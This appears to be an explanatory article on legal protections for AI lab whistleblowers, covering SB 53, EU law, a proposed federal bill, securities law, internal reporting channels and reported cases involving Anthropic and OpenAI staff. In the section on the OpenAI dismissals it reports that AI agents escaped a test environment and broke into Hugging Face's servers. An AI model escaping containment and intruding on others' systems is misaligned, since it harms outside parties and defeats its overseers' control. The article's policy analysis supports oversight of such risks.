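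SB 53's definitions are narrow. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that drove hundreds of users to suicide one at a time might not qualify. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, which might mean a few safety researchers or much of the company. It probably doesn't cover contractors.

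All employees can report violations of SB 53, including a lab's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Staff can therefore lawfully report more if the promises in that framework are more specific.

If an employee sues under SB 53 and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial to a frontier lab. Damages from a lawsuit could be much larger, since the employee might claim millions of dollars in lost shares.

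A 2019 EU directive protects staff, contractors, shareholders and former employees who report breaches of many EU laws, including, from August 2026, the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave danger would often be a breach. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when earlier reports got no adequate response or the danger is imminent. It is unclear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco.

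The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap in US federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee with six cosponsors, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. It would protect private-sector AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both proposals were still pending in August.

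Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom runs a nonprofit that advises AI whistleblowers, support the bill but want it to say that taking back equity is unlawful retaliation. One added sentence would make this clear. As written, a court might decide that the bill covers equity, or might treat the value of a private company's shares as too speculative to compensate.

Congress could also weaken existing protections. A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on the draft's wording, the override might remove SB 53's whistleblower rules before any federal replacement exists.

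| Law | Who may receive the report | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | No |
| SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and the employee is covered |
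| EU directive and AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | Generally no, but the AI Act makes ignoring many dangers a breach |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Regulators, Congress, managers | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |

None of these laws protects an employee who publishes weights. The American laws protect reports to particular people, and a public download reaches everyone. The EU directive allows some public disclosures, but only if the person reasonably believes that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal a breach. Weights reveal almost nothing about whether a company broke the law, and publishing them could cause the harm that the employee fears.

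### What a stock market listing adds

Once a company is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars it from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders or breaches of SEC rules, even if they only told a manager. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees don't have to prove the company meant to retaliate. An employee who wins can get their job back and compensation for what they lost, which could include shares. Employees have only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

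Anthropic's staff have had this protection since its IPO in November 2026, and xAI's staff should have had it since SpaceX listed in June. OpenAI's staff mostly don't have it yet.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds double back pay, but only for people who reported to the SEC before the company retaliated. It also pays them 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects when penalties exceed $1 million. On an $18 million penalty, that would be $1.8 million to $5.4 million, similar to the hypothetical engineer's $4 million of unvested shares. Dodd-Frank can apply to private companies that break securities law, so the company doesn't have to be publicly listed for these rewards to be available.

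Neither law covers a dangerous model as such. A safety problem becomes a securities problem when the company misleads investors about it, for instance by claiming to test every model for biological risks when it has skipped the tests. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Dodd-Frank can protect AI staff when a company breaks securities law in marketing or deploying its technology. A listed lab must publish far more about its risks than a private one, which gives staff more statements to check against what they see at work.

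### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, saying in a post that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days. He told Axios that staff had to stay six months before any shares vested, so he left two months before any of his would have vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

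Coxon presented the loss as a reason to believe him, since he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial interest in AI through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning about the entire industry would hardly raise their value.

As far as published accounts show, he gave his opinion and revealed no secrets, so he did not need a whistleblower law. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but was worried that it might. No existing law requires a company to answer that kind of concern.

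Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger presumably held a good deal of Anthropic stock when he replied, ten weeks before the IPO. So equity doesn't silence everyone, at least at a company that tolerates such criticism, but nobody knows how many colleagues agreed with Coxon and decided to wait for their shares.

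His resignation was the main reason a group of senators began working on an AI safety bill, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By October 1, OpenAI had dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team.

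OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had done.

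The researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She said it had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

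In a joint letter on October 8, they denied having leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them as part of his work with other companies. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to give outside evaluators less access.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have a good reason for not publishing details about former employees, and it may also have treated minor breaches as major ones. Wang's account describes a common failure, in which a company leaves people with access they no longer need and can later treat their use of it as misconduct. Access that expires automatically would have protected both sides.

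Published accounts of the dispute do not mention the researchers' shares. If OpenAI kept its 2024 promise, the researchers kept their vested shares and lost the unvested ones. At the company's average stock pay of $1.5 million a year, someone with two years of vesting left would lose roughly $3 million, ignoring any change in the share price.

The case also shows that an employee who shares information with METR has no clear protection under SB 53 or the trade secrets immunity, because METR is neither a government body nor the employee's manager. Staff who work with outside evaluators therefore depend on their employer's permission. A lab should put that permission in writing, stating what the employee may share and who can change the terms. Otherwise an employee and a manager can later disagree in good faith about what the company allowed.

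### Reporting channels inside the companies

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy bans retaliation, tells staff that they may contact government agencies and describes a hotline that accepts anonymous reports.

Anthropic made its main promises about disclosure in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, it said staff could anonymously report breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, with a way to take reports to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the terms exist.

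Google and Meta rely mostly on company-wide codes of conduct, which ban retaliation and offer helplines for all kinds of complaints. xAI's 2025 safety framework includes a brief statement that employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agreed not to retaliate and to tell staff every year about their whistleblower policy.

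SB 53 now requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share reports every quarter with all directors except those accused in them.

An anonymous report may still reveal who made it. If only five people saw a test result, a report about it narrows the search to those five. The Institute for Law & AI warned that companies can probably identify many of the employees who report anonymously, and that SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying. A lab could have an outside firm receive the reports and pass on only what investigators need.

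A policy against retaliation also does little to reassure employees who mainly fear losing their shares, unless it mentions shares. OpenAI's promise about vested equity is the clearest of these statements, but employees who are dismissed still lose their unvested shares. A lab could promise that if it dismisses someone within a year of their good-faith report, their shares will keep vesting until an independent reviewer has reviewed the case. Some people facing dismissal would file a weak report to gain vesting time, so the reviewer would need to decide quickly, perhaps within 60 days.

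### One engineer's choices

Suppose the engineer works on tests for biological risks at a listed California lab. The engineer has $4 million in unvested shares and $6 million in vested shares, and the lab uses the narrow forfeiture clause with the exception for reports. The lab's latest model gives detailed help with growing a dangerous virus, and the lab plans to release it next week.

The engineer should first read the lab's published safety framework. If the lab promised there to get an outside review before any such release and then skipped the review, it has probably violated SB 53. Any employee can then report the violation to the attorney general, and the trade secrets immunity also applies. If the lab made no such promise, the engineer depends on the narrower protection for catastrophic risks, which should cover someone who tests for this danger.

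| Route | Legal protection | What it puts at stake in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or anonymous internal channel | SB 53 | $4m unvested, if the lab retaliates |
| Attorney general or a federal authority | SB 53; trade secrets immunity if the lab may have broken the law | $4m unvested, if the lab retaliates |
| SEC | Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, if the lab misled investors | $4m unvested, if the lab retaliates; possible reward |
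| Resigning and speaking without revealing secrets | Little needed | $4m unvested, for certain |
| Giving test results to a reporter | Probably none | $4m unvested, and possible damages |
| Publishing the weights | None | All $10m, and possible prison |

If the engineer sees a 10% chance that the lab would dismiss them for an internal report, the expected loss is $400,000. If they also expect a 50% chance of recovering the shares in court, it falls to $200,000. Resigning as Coxon did would cost the full $4 million. So a lab that wants to hear about problems has to persuade staff that the chance of retaliation is low, though it doesn't have to eliminate the expected loss from reporting.

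Reporting internally is usually quickest, because a manager can stop a launch the same day. With only a week left, the engineer could set a deadline of a day or two and go to the attorney general if nobody responds. SB 53 does not require employees to report internally first. But the attorney general may not be able to act in time, and has no clear power to stop a release that breaks no law.

Before collecting any documents, the engineer should also talk to a lawyer whom the company doesn't pay. Good notes of dates, file names and conversations will often give an investigator enough to request the documents from the company.

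If the lab dismisses the engineer anyway, the shares stop vesting, and a lawsuit could take years. SB 53 lets a judge issue a temporary order before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the lab broke the law, and requires the judge to consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff. An order that gave the engineer their job back could also keep the shares vesting until the court decides.
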